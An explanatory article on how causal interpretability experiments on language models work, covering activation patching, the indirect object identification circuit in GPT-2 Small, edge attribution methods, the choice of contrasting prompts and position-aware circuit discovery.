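# Why causal interpretability relies on templated prompts, and the attempts to move beyond them

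## How a causal experiment on a language model works

Causal interpretability is the study of language models by intervention. A researcher changes a value inside a model while the model processes a prompt, measures how the output changes, and infers which internal parts produce a given behaviour. The approach belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the wider effort to explain what neural networks do in terms of their internal mechanisms. Much of the work has a safety motive. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers hope that knowledge of a model's inner workings will help them detect and control dangerous behaviour.

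The standard experiment compares two prompts that differ in one detail. Researchers usually produce these prompts from templates, which are fixed sentences with slots for names, places or objects. Deployed models rarely receive prompts like these, so it matters why the method relies on templates and how far its findings apply to other prompts.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common name like "Mary" is a single token, while a rarer name may be split into two or three. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its place in the text. In GPT-2 Small, the model used in much of the work below, each vector has 768 numbers.

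From there, each token position has its own running vector, which passes up through the layers of the model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and everything that earlier layers have added.

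Each layer has attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between positions, followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. At each position, an attention head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of their information to the stream at that position. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an attention head brings "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", and an MLP combines the two into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

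After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable next token.

An activation is a vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position while processing a prompt. A component is a part of the model that a researcher can intervene on, such as an attention head or an MLP layer. Components pass information to each other by adding to a shared sum, so a researcher can replace one component's contribution and leave the others in place, as all the experiments below require.

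### The indirect object identification task

In 2022 a group at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, set out to explain one complete behaviour of GPT-2 Small. OpenAI had released the model in 2019. It has about 117 million parameters and 12 layers, with 12 attention heads in each, which made it small even then. The behaviour that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose was the completion of sentences like this one:

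"When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. John, the subject, appears twice. Wang and colleagues named the task indirect object identification, or IOI. They generated their sentences from 15 templates, with the two names in both orders, and filled the slots at random from a list of 100 English first names and short lists of common places and objects. Each word in these lists was a single token.

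The model's score was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A difference of 0 means the two names are equally probable, and a difference of 3 makes "Mary" about twenty times as probable as "John". Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 Small's average difference was 3.56, and it gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains a practical advantage of this measure. Some components only help to establish that a name should come next. They raise the scores of "John" and "Mary" equally, so subtracting one score from the other cancels their effect and leaves the part of the computation that chooses between the names.

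### Activation patching

The central technique is activation patching, replacing an activation in one run of the model with its value from another run and measuring the change in output. One run uses a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour under study, and the other uses a corrupted prompt, which is an altered version of the clean one. For the sentence above, a suitable corrupted prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer becomes "John". The two prompts form a minimal pair because they differ only in the detail under study.

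*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure with three runs. The logit differences here are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, and each is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds the model the clean prompt and stores its activations. The logit difference is 3.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt. It now favours "John", and the logit difference is −1.
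3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, say the output of a single head at the final position, with its stored clean value. Everything downstream recomputes as normal. The logit difference is 2.

The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 3 + 1 = 4, and the patch closed 2 + 1 = 3 of it, so it restored 75% of the behaviour. A researcher repeats the third run for each activation of interest to map where the relevant information is located.

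In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda describes such a map for an IOI pair of this type. He patched the whole residual stream one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only patches at the second subject name (the one word that differs between the prompts) restored the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final position and stayed there. Patching the positions in between had no effect. The map shows where the information travels but not what the model computes from it along the way.

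These percentages can be misleading, because a patch that merely damages the model can also raise them. If the damaged model no longer prefers either name, the logit difference rises from −1 to 0, and the patch appears to restore 25% of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

The example above put a clean activation into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. This tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising does the opposite, putting a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the original activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. If noising one head lowered the logit difference from 3 to 0, it would remove 75% of the behaviour.

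Noising and denoising can give opposite results. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two components, A and B, that feed a third. If the third needs both inputs, denoising A alone does not restore the behaviour, because B still has its corrupted value, but noising either one breaks it. If either input is enough, denoising A or B restores the behaviour, and noising only one has no effect because the other is still sufficient. Both arrangements occur in real models. The result also depends on the corrupted prompt, since patching can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two runs.

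### The circuit in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output, mainly using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. They took the replacement activations from sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer.

Wang and colleagues began with the direct route from each head to the logits. Patching this route for a few heads in the last layers sharply reduced the logit difference. At the final position, these heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object, and they copy whatever name they attend to, so the team called them name mover heads. To check the copying, they passed names through the heads' weights in isolation. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less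 than 20% for an average head.

The next step was to find what makes the name movers favour Mary. Path patching identified four heads in layers 7 and 8, where Nanda's map shows the information moving between positions. These S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend from the final position to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to John. They depend on earlier heads that detect the repeated name. Duplicate token heads detect it directly, by attending from the second "John" to the first, and two other types of head together detect it indirectly.

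Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. "Interpretability in the Wild" describes the work as the largest known attempt at the time to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model end to end.

It also yielded a prediction that if the model relies on repetition to rule out John, it should make more errors when Mary is repeated as well. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone is unlikely to explain the errors. They concede that someone could have found these failures without the circuit.

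Wang and colleagues documented gaps in their own account. When they disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Two heads consistently pushed the output towards the wrong name. A search for weak points found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by as much as 3.09 in logit difference. The role of the MLP layers remained largely unexplained, and later work has questioned whether IOI has a single circuit.

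### Circuits as sets of edges

Wang and colleagues described their circuit mainly as a collection of heads. Later studies often use a finer description based on edges, the connections through which one component's output feeds into another. Every component adds to the residual stream and every later component reads from it, so the number of edges grows quickly with the number of components. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). A circuit is then a subset of edges that a researcher claims is responsible for a behaviour. Hanna and colleagues define the behaviour as a set of minimal pairs together with a metric such as the logit difference.

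To test the claim, a researcher runs the model on the clean prompts but feeds corrupted activations through every edge outside the circuit. If the circuit really does the work, the output should barely change. The usual score is normalised faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here b is the full model's average metric on the clean prompts, b′ is its average on the corrupted prompts, and m is the average when only the circuit works normally. This is the calculation that gave 75% above, applied to a whole set of edges at once. A score of 1 means the circuit alone matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that push towards the wrong answer.

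*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, uses a formula of the same form. Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside their circuit with average activations and found that the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. This figure is a raw proportion, so it can't be compared directly with a normalised score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that small, reasonable-looking changes of method often shift faithfulness scores significantly.

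### Estimating every edge at once

Patching each edge in GPT-2 Small separately would take 32,491 patched runs for every pair of prompts, and larger models have far more edges. Nanda proposed attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching. A gradient measures how much the output would change for a tiny change in a given activation, and a single backward pass computes the gradients for all activations. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster than activation patching for testing every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small.

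Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges and called the result edge attribution patching, or EAP. For an edge from component u to component v, the score in Hanna and colleagues' notation is:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(x)

The term in brackets is the difference between u's output on the corrupted prompt and its output on the clean prompt x. The second term is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input of v, where the loss is the metric with its sign reversed. Suppose u's output is a single number, 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.4. EAP would predict that corrupting the edge raises the loss by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for all edges, and the researcher keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

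EAP's main weakness is that it assumes the loss changes linearly. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates correlated only loosely with the true patching effects (R² = 0.27). The worst case is an edge that EAP scores as zero because its gradient is zero at the clean prompt, even though a larger change would greatly affect the loss.

Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. Their method takes the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt and averages the results:

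score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/K) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/K)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to K

In this formula x and x′ stand for the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, so the model runs on numerical blends of the two. Hanna and colleagues used K = 5 steps. The improvement over plain EAP depended on the task. On subject–verb agreement, plain EAP found only completely unfaithful circuits until it was allowed 1,000 edges, while EAP-IG avoided this failure. On IOI, with the logit difference as the metric, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real activation patching quickly passed 0.8. Mueller and colleagues later found that EAP-IG performed best on average across their benchmark. EAP-IG is still an estimate, and Nanda recommends using attribution patching to generate hypotheses for more rigorous tests.

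Nearly all of this work uses IOI sentences like the one about John, Mary and the drink. Syed and colleagues tested EAP on them, Hanna and colleagues generated 1,000 with Wang and colleagues' program, and Mueller and colleagues produced 40,000 for their benchmark. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task, for three reasons: the answer is a single token, so it is easy to score; the template varies along controlled dimensions; and there is an existing literature to compare results with. The third reason is one of convenience, and it means people keep studying tasks that are already well studied. The first two may have more to do with the method itself. Wang and colleagues, for instance, restricted themselves to one-token words so that their sentences would line up when they averaged activations.

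## What a pair of contrasting prompts contributes

A researcher who intervenes on an activation has to replace it with another value, because the later layers always receive some vector at that point. Setting the activation to zero is also a replacement, since a vector of zeros affects the later layers just as any other vector does. The choice of value determines what the experiment measures. In most causal experiments, the value comes from the other prompt of a minimal pair.

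### The minimal pair

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use a strict form of minimal pair. The new words take up as many tokens as the old ones, and the corrupted prompt has its own correct answer, so either prompt could serve as the clean one. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" meet these conditions, with the correct answers "Paris" and "Rome".

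The same approach works for other tasks. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, uses pairs that differ in the word, the letter to count, or both, so the correct count changes while the form of the question stays the same. Wang and colleagues' replacement sentences, which use three unrelated names, are a looser contrast because they have no correct answer.

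The pair determines what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations on this prompt reflect, among other things, that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a fact about a location. Patching in activations from an Italian translation locates the parts of the model that represent the language, while patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark. To find the parts that determine which property of the landmark the model recalls, a researcher could contrast "in the city of" with "in the country of".

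Patching only reveals components whose activations differ between the two runs, so it leaves out the processing that the prompts share. This separates the computation under study from general processing such as grammar, but it also hides components that the model needs. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that deal with the two politicians, but misses any components that establish that the answer should be a country. The resulting circuit therefore explains why the model outputs "Germany" rather than "America", but not why it outputs a country.

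Heimersheim and Nanda list several contrasts for an IOI prompt in which the names appear in the order John, Mary, John and the answer is Mary. Each one exposes something different:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | The answer is now John, the first name | The identity and position of the indirect object |
| Mary, John, Mary | The answer is now John, still the second name | The identity of the indirect object, but not its position |
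| Alice, Bob, Alice | Both names, in the same pattern | Where the model represents the names |
| John, Mary, Alice | No name appears twice | The detection of a repeated name |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the names, and the repetition | All the components relevant to the task |

Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of which names to corrupt affects which heads patching identifies. When they corrupted the second "John", patching one head at a time missed most of the three name mover heads. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for exploring what each component does, but to confirm a whole circuit they recommend a wide range of prompts that varies everything the circuit supposedly handles.

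### Zeros, noise, averages and other prompts

The simplest replacement value is a vector of zeros, which requires no second prompt. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which score language models' answers. The paper recommends zeros only when no contrasting pair is available. Zero has no special meaning inside a model. A component may contribute something on every prompt, and zeros remove that contribution along with the information of interest.

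Another option is to add Gaussian noise to the vectors of the key tokens, such as the name of a landmark. Meng and colleagues did this in 2022, then restored clean activations to see which ones brought back the answer. This method also avoids the need for a second prompt, but the result depends heavily on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer.

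The remaining options are to replace the activation with its average over many prompts or with its value on one other prompt. Both remove information that varies across the chosen prompts and keep what is constant. A drawback of averaging is that the result may be a vector no single prompt produces.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, shows that which edges belong in a circuit can depend on the replacement value. They used a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so they knew its mechanism. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge carries only positional information, which is the same for every input. Patching in its value from another input therefore has no effect, and the edge doesn't belong in the circuit. Patching in zeros destroys the positional information,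 so by that test the edge is essential.

Earlier researchers had treated the zero-based circuit as the correct answer, and three automatic methods appeared not to recover it fully. All three methods used or approximated values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues compared them with the circuit that fits such values, and had all three work on edges, each method recovered it perfectly. They draw the same distinction for IOI, where zeros suit a researcher who wants to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and averages over similar sentences suit one who takes that decision as given and wants to isolate the choice between the names.

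In larger models nobody knows the true circuit, and the choice of value can shift the apparent location of a behaviour. Meng and colleagues had used noise to argue that models recall facts in their early and middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with token replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, token replacement located the effect more sharply than noise did.

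On IOI, Zhang and Nanda identified different heads depending on whether they used noise or token replacement. With noise, one duplicate token head appeared to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had shown that it helps. The attention patterns may explain the difference. After token replacement, the name movers still focus on one name, with the two names exchanged, but noise splits their attention between the names, at average weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after token replacement but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information. They recommend token replacement wherever possible, and noise when no suitable word of the right length exists.

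Faithfulness scores are just as sensitive. Wang and colleagues got their score of 87% for the IOI circuit by replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they replaced edges instead of heads, and lower scores when they used values from individual prompts instead of averages. The test that best matched the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it gave a median well above 100%. Scores also varied widely between sentences, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit can match the model on average and still fail on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their procedure exactly, test a circuit made of edges by replacing edges, and report the worst case as well as the average.

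### The greater-than task

Even with realistic prompts, a researcher has to choose which contrast to use. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be higher than 41. The sentences come from a template with 120 nouns. The score is the total probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones, and GPT-2 Small achieved 81.7%.

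"How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?" uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 41. The corrupted prompts change the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that normally favours years after 41 will then favour years after 01, including wrong answers such as 1720. In the circuit the paper identifies, attention heads carry the start year to the final position, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 raise the probability of later years. With only this circuit working normally, the model kept 89.5% of its score.

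Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, object that a start year ending in 01 is a poor contrast because the model must still make a greater-than comparison to rule out 00. Using a method that traces predictions through the model without patching, they measured how often each head contributed. The heads in Hanna and colleagues' circuit were about as important on sentences with 01 as on the original ones. They became less important when the start year ended in 00, which rules out almost no continuations. Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on the contrast a person chooses.

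The two findings can be reconciled because Ferrando and Voita measured how much a head contributes to a prediction, whereas patching measures the effect of swapping its output. A head that copies "41" to the end of one sentence and "01" to the end of another may contribute equally to both predictions, but its outputs differ, so patching can detect it. The 01 contrast is suited to finding the components that carry and use the start year, while the 00 contrast comes closer to showing which components the model needs to make a comparison at all.

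Tokenization also complicates prompts ending in 00. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "1700" as one token but splits "1741" into two, so Hanna and colleagues excluded years like 1700. A prompt ending in 00 must therefore either be one token shorter or contain a split that the tokenizer never produces from ordinary text. This could explain some of the change that Ferrando and Voita observed.

More recent evidence from protein models suggests that the choice of contrast can matter less. These models are trained on amino acid sequences in much the same way that language models are trained on text. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, sometimes with small differences. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) hid one amino acid in one copy and studied how the models use the other copy to fill the gap.

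To create a contrast, they corrupted the copy that the model had to consult. In a model called ESM-3, they compared circuits from four kinds of corruption:

- replacing every amino acid with its most likely evolutionary substitute
- replacing half of them with very unlikely substitutes
- shuffling the segment
- masking the whole segment

The likely substitutes gave the smallest circuits, which were mostly inside the circuits found with the other contrasts. Circuits remained about as faithful when the researchers tested them with a different corruption. Of the neurons that mattered with the likely substitutes, 83.29% also mattered with shuffling. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the contrast affected the size of the circuit more than the underlying mechanism.

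All four corruptions remove the same information, the repeat, whereas moving from 01 to 00 changes which information the two prompts share. How a researcher removes information may matter less than which information they remove, as long as the model still works normally. Two behaviours in two models are weak evidence for a general rule, though.

### What a good pair leaves uncertain

Both prompts in a good pair are realistic, but the patched run combines their activations, possibly in a way that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a model's natural activations have two coordinates and fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on the edge of the circle, but patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives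 (1, 1), which lies outside it, about 1.41 from the centre. The same problem can arise with any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

Grant and colleagues also found divergence in three widely used intervention methods. None of the three was ordinary patching of a whole component, so the size of the problem there is less clear. Some divergence is harmless, for example when it lies in a direction that later layers ignore. Divergence is harmful when it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive.

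To show how this can happen, they built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to an activation from class B makes the network answer A. In one case, however, that answer depends entirely on a hidden unit that no natural A input activates. The output appears to confirm the researcher's hypothesis, but the mechanism behind it is an artefact. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produces A in some contexts and a third answer in others, so a test in a single context could miss the problem.

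Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched activations diverge from natural ones and testing each intervention in several contexts. In the small network, projecting the patched activation back into the range of natural A activations exposed the false result. They also trained one patching method with a penalty for divergence. In a Llama-based language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without reducing accuracy. The penalty applies to both harmless and harmful divergence, and they have no reliable way to tell the two apart.

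Normally inactive pathways cause a related problem when researchers patch only part of an activation. They usually do this to isolate a single feature, so they choose a direction in activation space and replace only the value along it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a patch can have the intended effect even if the model doesn't use that direction.

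In a simplified example, the activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts but doesn't affect anything later in the model. The second can change the output but is the same for both prompts. The activation is (2, 0) on one prompt and (0, 0) on the other. Patching from the first prompt into the second along the diagonal gives (1, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1, a value it had on neither prompt.

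Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in GPT-2 Small with IOI prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names. They trained a direction in the MLP of layer 8 so that patching along it would make the model favour the other name. The patch reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly increased the logit difference, which would be unexpected if the layer carried the information.

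A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, with reductions of 140.7% before the equivalent removal and 127.5% after it. (A reduction above 100% means the model now tends to prefer the other name.) Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, where later layers have no other source for the information. They also recommend checking what a direction does inside the model, not only how it affects the output.

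Patching a whole component avoids this particular illusion, but its effect still depends on the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure this dependence as an interaction:

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

For one name mover head in GPT-2 Small, denoising raised the logit difference by 2.575, while noising lowered it by 0.294. The interaction is therefore 0.294 − 2.575 = −2.281. The head ranks first among the 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising.

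Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is limited by how much changing the prompt changes the component's output, how much it changes the information that bypasses the component, and how nonlinear the later layers are. Close pairs tend to keep the first two small. On subject–verb agreement, where only one word changes between singular and plural, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the prompts swapped the names and 0.509 when they used three unrelated names. The unrelated names gave 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. But similar wording doesn't guarantee a small interaction. Hanna and colleagues' greater-than contrast changes only two digits, yet the correlation in GPT-2 Small was 0.513.

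Close pairs also hide parts of the circuit. If the IOI prompts merely swap names, both contain a repeated name, and much of the activity that detects repetition cancels out. All four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, then rank outside the top 26 under noising. With unrelated names, one of these heads ranks second. A researcher may therefore have to choose between a contrast with small interactions and one that reveals more of the mechanism.

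Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest reporting interactions instead of trying to eliminate them. A large interaction is a sign that a component's importance depends on the prompt, or that ranking components one at a time will miss some. Accounting for every interaction would require testing combinations of components, which is impractical in large models.

### Behaviours without an obvious pair

Names, landmarks and years are easy to swap, but many behaviours have no obvious contrasting prompt. If a user asks a model to summarise an article in French, patching between that prompt and one that says "German" would mainly locate where the model represents the requested language. The model follows an instruction in both cases, so patching would largely miss whatever it does to follow instructions in general.

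Deleting the instruction would avoid this, but the prompts would then differ in length and in the kind of text that should come next. Replacing it with an unrelated sentence could fix the length, but would still change the topic and purpose of the prompt. Patching would pick up all these differences, and a researcher would struggle to separate them from following the instruction.

Some datasets already contain contrasting pairs. Preference data, for example, contain two answers to the same request, one of which people preferred. *reward-lens* treats the preferred answer as clean and the other as corrupted. But the two answers can differ in length, tone and accuracy at once, so one comparison can't show which difference a component responds to. Software can propose new pairs, but someone still has to decide what the two prompts should have in common. Without a pair, *reward-lens* uses zeros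 instead, and the experiment no longer separates the behaviour from everything else the component does.

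## Matching token positions across prompts

After choosing a contrast, a researcher still has to match token positions between the prompts. Swapping activations is informative only if the two positions involved play the same role, and such positions are called aligned positions. Most studies also combine results from hundreds of prompts, which creates a second matching problem.

### Two kinds of alignment

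The greater-than task illustrates both problems. If each word and each pair of digits counts as one token, "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" has 12 tokens, and "41" is the eighth. Replacing "war" with "Black Plague" gives the prompt 13 tokens and moves everything after the noun along by one, so the eighth token becomes "17".

Suppose the war sentence is the clean prompt, and the corrupted prompt is about the Black Plague and has the start year 1701. A patch at position 8 would replace the activation at "41", the last two digits of the war's start year, with the one at "17", the first two digits of the plague's. A patch at position 12, where the model predicts the end year of the war, would insert the activation at the word "year". The corrupted prompt's last token has no counterpart in the clean prompt.

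A researcher can avoid this by using the same noun in both prompts. Two Black Plague sentences with the start years 1741 and 1701 line up perfectly. But averaging scores over many pairs can still combine pairs that don't line up with each other. The average for position 8 would mix the effect of "41" in the war sentences with the effect of "17" in the Black Plague sentences.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) and EAP-IG strictly require the two prompts in a pair to have the same number of tokens, because both methods combine the prompts position by position. For this reason, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) creates each corrupted prompt through a small change that preserves the token count. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) does the same for logical reasoning, altering facts or rules but keeping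 the prompt's format and length. Equal length does not guarantee that the prompts align, since they can still have tokens with different roles at the same position.

### What a sum over positions loses

Researchers usually avoid the problem across a dataset by ignoring positions. They add up each edge's scores over all positions in a prompt, which gives one number per edge for each prompt, whatever the prompt's length. Ordinary EAP finds circuits this way, so each edge is in the circuit either at every position or at none.

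One problem with adding up an edge's scores across positions is that they can cancel. An edge that scores +5 at one position and −5 at another has a total of 0, so it ranks below an edge that scores +1 at a single position. The total is a reasonable estimate of the effect of patching the edge at both positions at once, because the two effects would roughly offset each other, but it's a poor guide to whether the model uses the edge.

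Adding an edge's scores across positions can also overestimate its importance. For example, an edge that scores 1 at each of ten positions totals 10 and outranks an edge that scores 5 at the one position where the model makes its choice.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both effects with IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small. To measure cancellation, they ranked the edges twice, once by the sum of absolute scores, where nothing can cancel, and once after adding up the signed scores within each prompt. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with only 3.9% when they applied a single ranking method to different subsets of the data.

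To test for overestimation, they compared the sum of absolute scores with the largest absolute score at any one position. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% in the control. For the top 10% of edges, the differences were smaller but still clear, at about 12% in both tests and just over 2% in the controls.

Makou and colleagues measured cancellation in five models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, on a task that involves continuing a repeated sequence of tokens. Between 7% and 13% of the total attribution cancelled across positions. This is a share of the scores, so it isn't directly comparable with the 17.1%, which measures a change in ranking. Between 64% and 74% of the attribution was at the final position, which limits how much the other positions could offset. Cancellation may be more serious in tasks where the computation is spread over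 several positions, such as IOI.

These measurements show that the treatment of positions changes which edges look important, but they don't show which ranking is better. An edge with a small effect at every position may still be important. A more direct test is whether circuits that distinguish between positions can reproduce the model's behaviour with fewer edges.

### Scoring edges at each position

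Haklay and colleagues developed position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) for this purpose. PEAP gives every component a separate copy at each token position. It uses the edge attribution patching (EAP) formula to score edges between components at the same position. It also adds edges for the steps by which attention heads move information between positions.

At each position, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much attention position t should pay to an earlier position s, the head compares the query at t with the key at s. It then collects the values, weighted by attention:

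head output at t = W · Σₛ aₜₛ vₛ, where the weights aₜₛ = softmax(qₜ · kₛ / √d)

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, and d is the length of the key vector. The softmax function turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and W converts the result into a vector that the head can add to the residual stream. PEAP has three edges for each pair of positions:

- The value edge puts the corrupted value at s into the sum and leaves the attention weights alone. It tests what information the head moves.
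- The key edge uses the corrupted key at s, which changes the attention weights. It tests what makes the earlier position attract attention.
- The query edge uses the corrupted query at t, but only in the comparison with position s. It tests what the later position is looking for.

In each case, PEAP recomputes the head's output and, as in EAP, multiplies the change by the gradient of the metric. Suppose a name mover head at the end of an IOI prompt puts a weight of 0.6 on "Mary", and the value there falls from 3 to 1 when corrupted. If every quantity is a single number and W is 1, the head's output falls by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. With a gradient of 0.5, PEAP predicts that the logit difference will fall by 0.6.

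GPT-2 Small's graph has 32,491 edges without positions. Haklay and colleagues report that adding positions raises this to an average of about 593,000 on one version of IOI, and that the position-level graph for Llama-3-8B has nearly 26 million.

The method builds a circuit by starting from the output at the final position. Among the edges that lead into a component already in the circuit, it repeatedly adds the one with the largest absolute score. It then deletes anything that has no path back to the input tokens.

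On the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, PEAP circuits were about as faithful as circuits that ignored positions, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction is expected, because a circuit that ignores positions has to include each of its edges at every position. But most of those extra copies turn out to be unnecessary, and the smaller circuit shows more specifically where in the prompt the computation happens.

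### Schemas

PEAP can average scores by position on the greater-than task because all the prompts come from one template and have the same length. Haklay and colleagues call this full alignment. IOI has 15 templates, so its prompts are only partially aligned. Wang and colleagues identified by hand five tokens that play the same role in every template: the indirect object, the subject's first mention, the token after it, the subject's second mention, and the final token.

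According to Haklay and colleagues, researchers had tried earlier position-aware methods only on fully aligned templates or on a handful of examples. To handle prompts of different lengths, they introduced schemas. A schema is an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover the whole prompt. Each span contains consecutive tokens with a common role, and the number of tokens can vary. A schema for the two greater-than sentences might look like this:

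| Span | War sentence | Positions | Black Plague sentence | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | The | 1 | The | 1 |
| Subject | war | 2 | Black Plague | 2–3 |
| Duration | lasted from the year | 3–6 | lasted from the year | 4–7 |
| Start century | 17 | 7 | 17 | 8 |
| Start year | 41 | 8 | 41 | 9 |
| Link | to the year | 9–11 | to the year | 10–12 |
| End century | 17 | 12 | 17 | 13 |

The researcher can now treat both sentences as having seven positions. The resulting graph, which Haklay and colleagues call an abstract computation graph, has one copy of each component per span. PEAP first scores the edges between the real tokens. It then scores each abstract edge by summing the scores of all the real edges between its two spans and averaging the sums over the prompts.

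For example, a head's value edge from the subject to the end century corresponds to one edge in the war sentence, which might score 0.3. In the Black Plague sentence, it corresponds to two edges, one from each word of the name, which might score 0.1 and 0.4. The totals are 0.3 and 0.5, so the abstract edge scores their average, 0.4.

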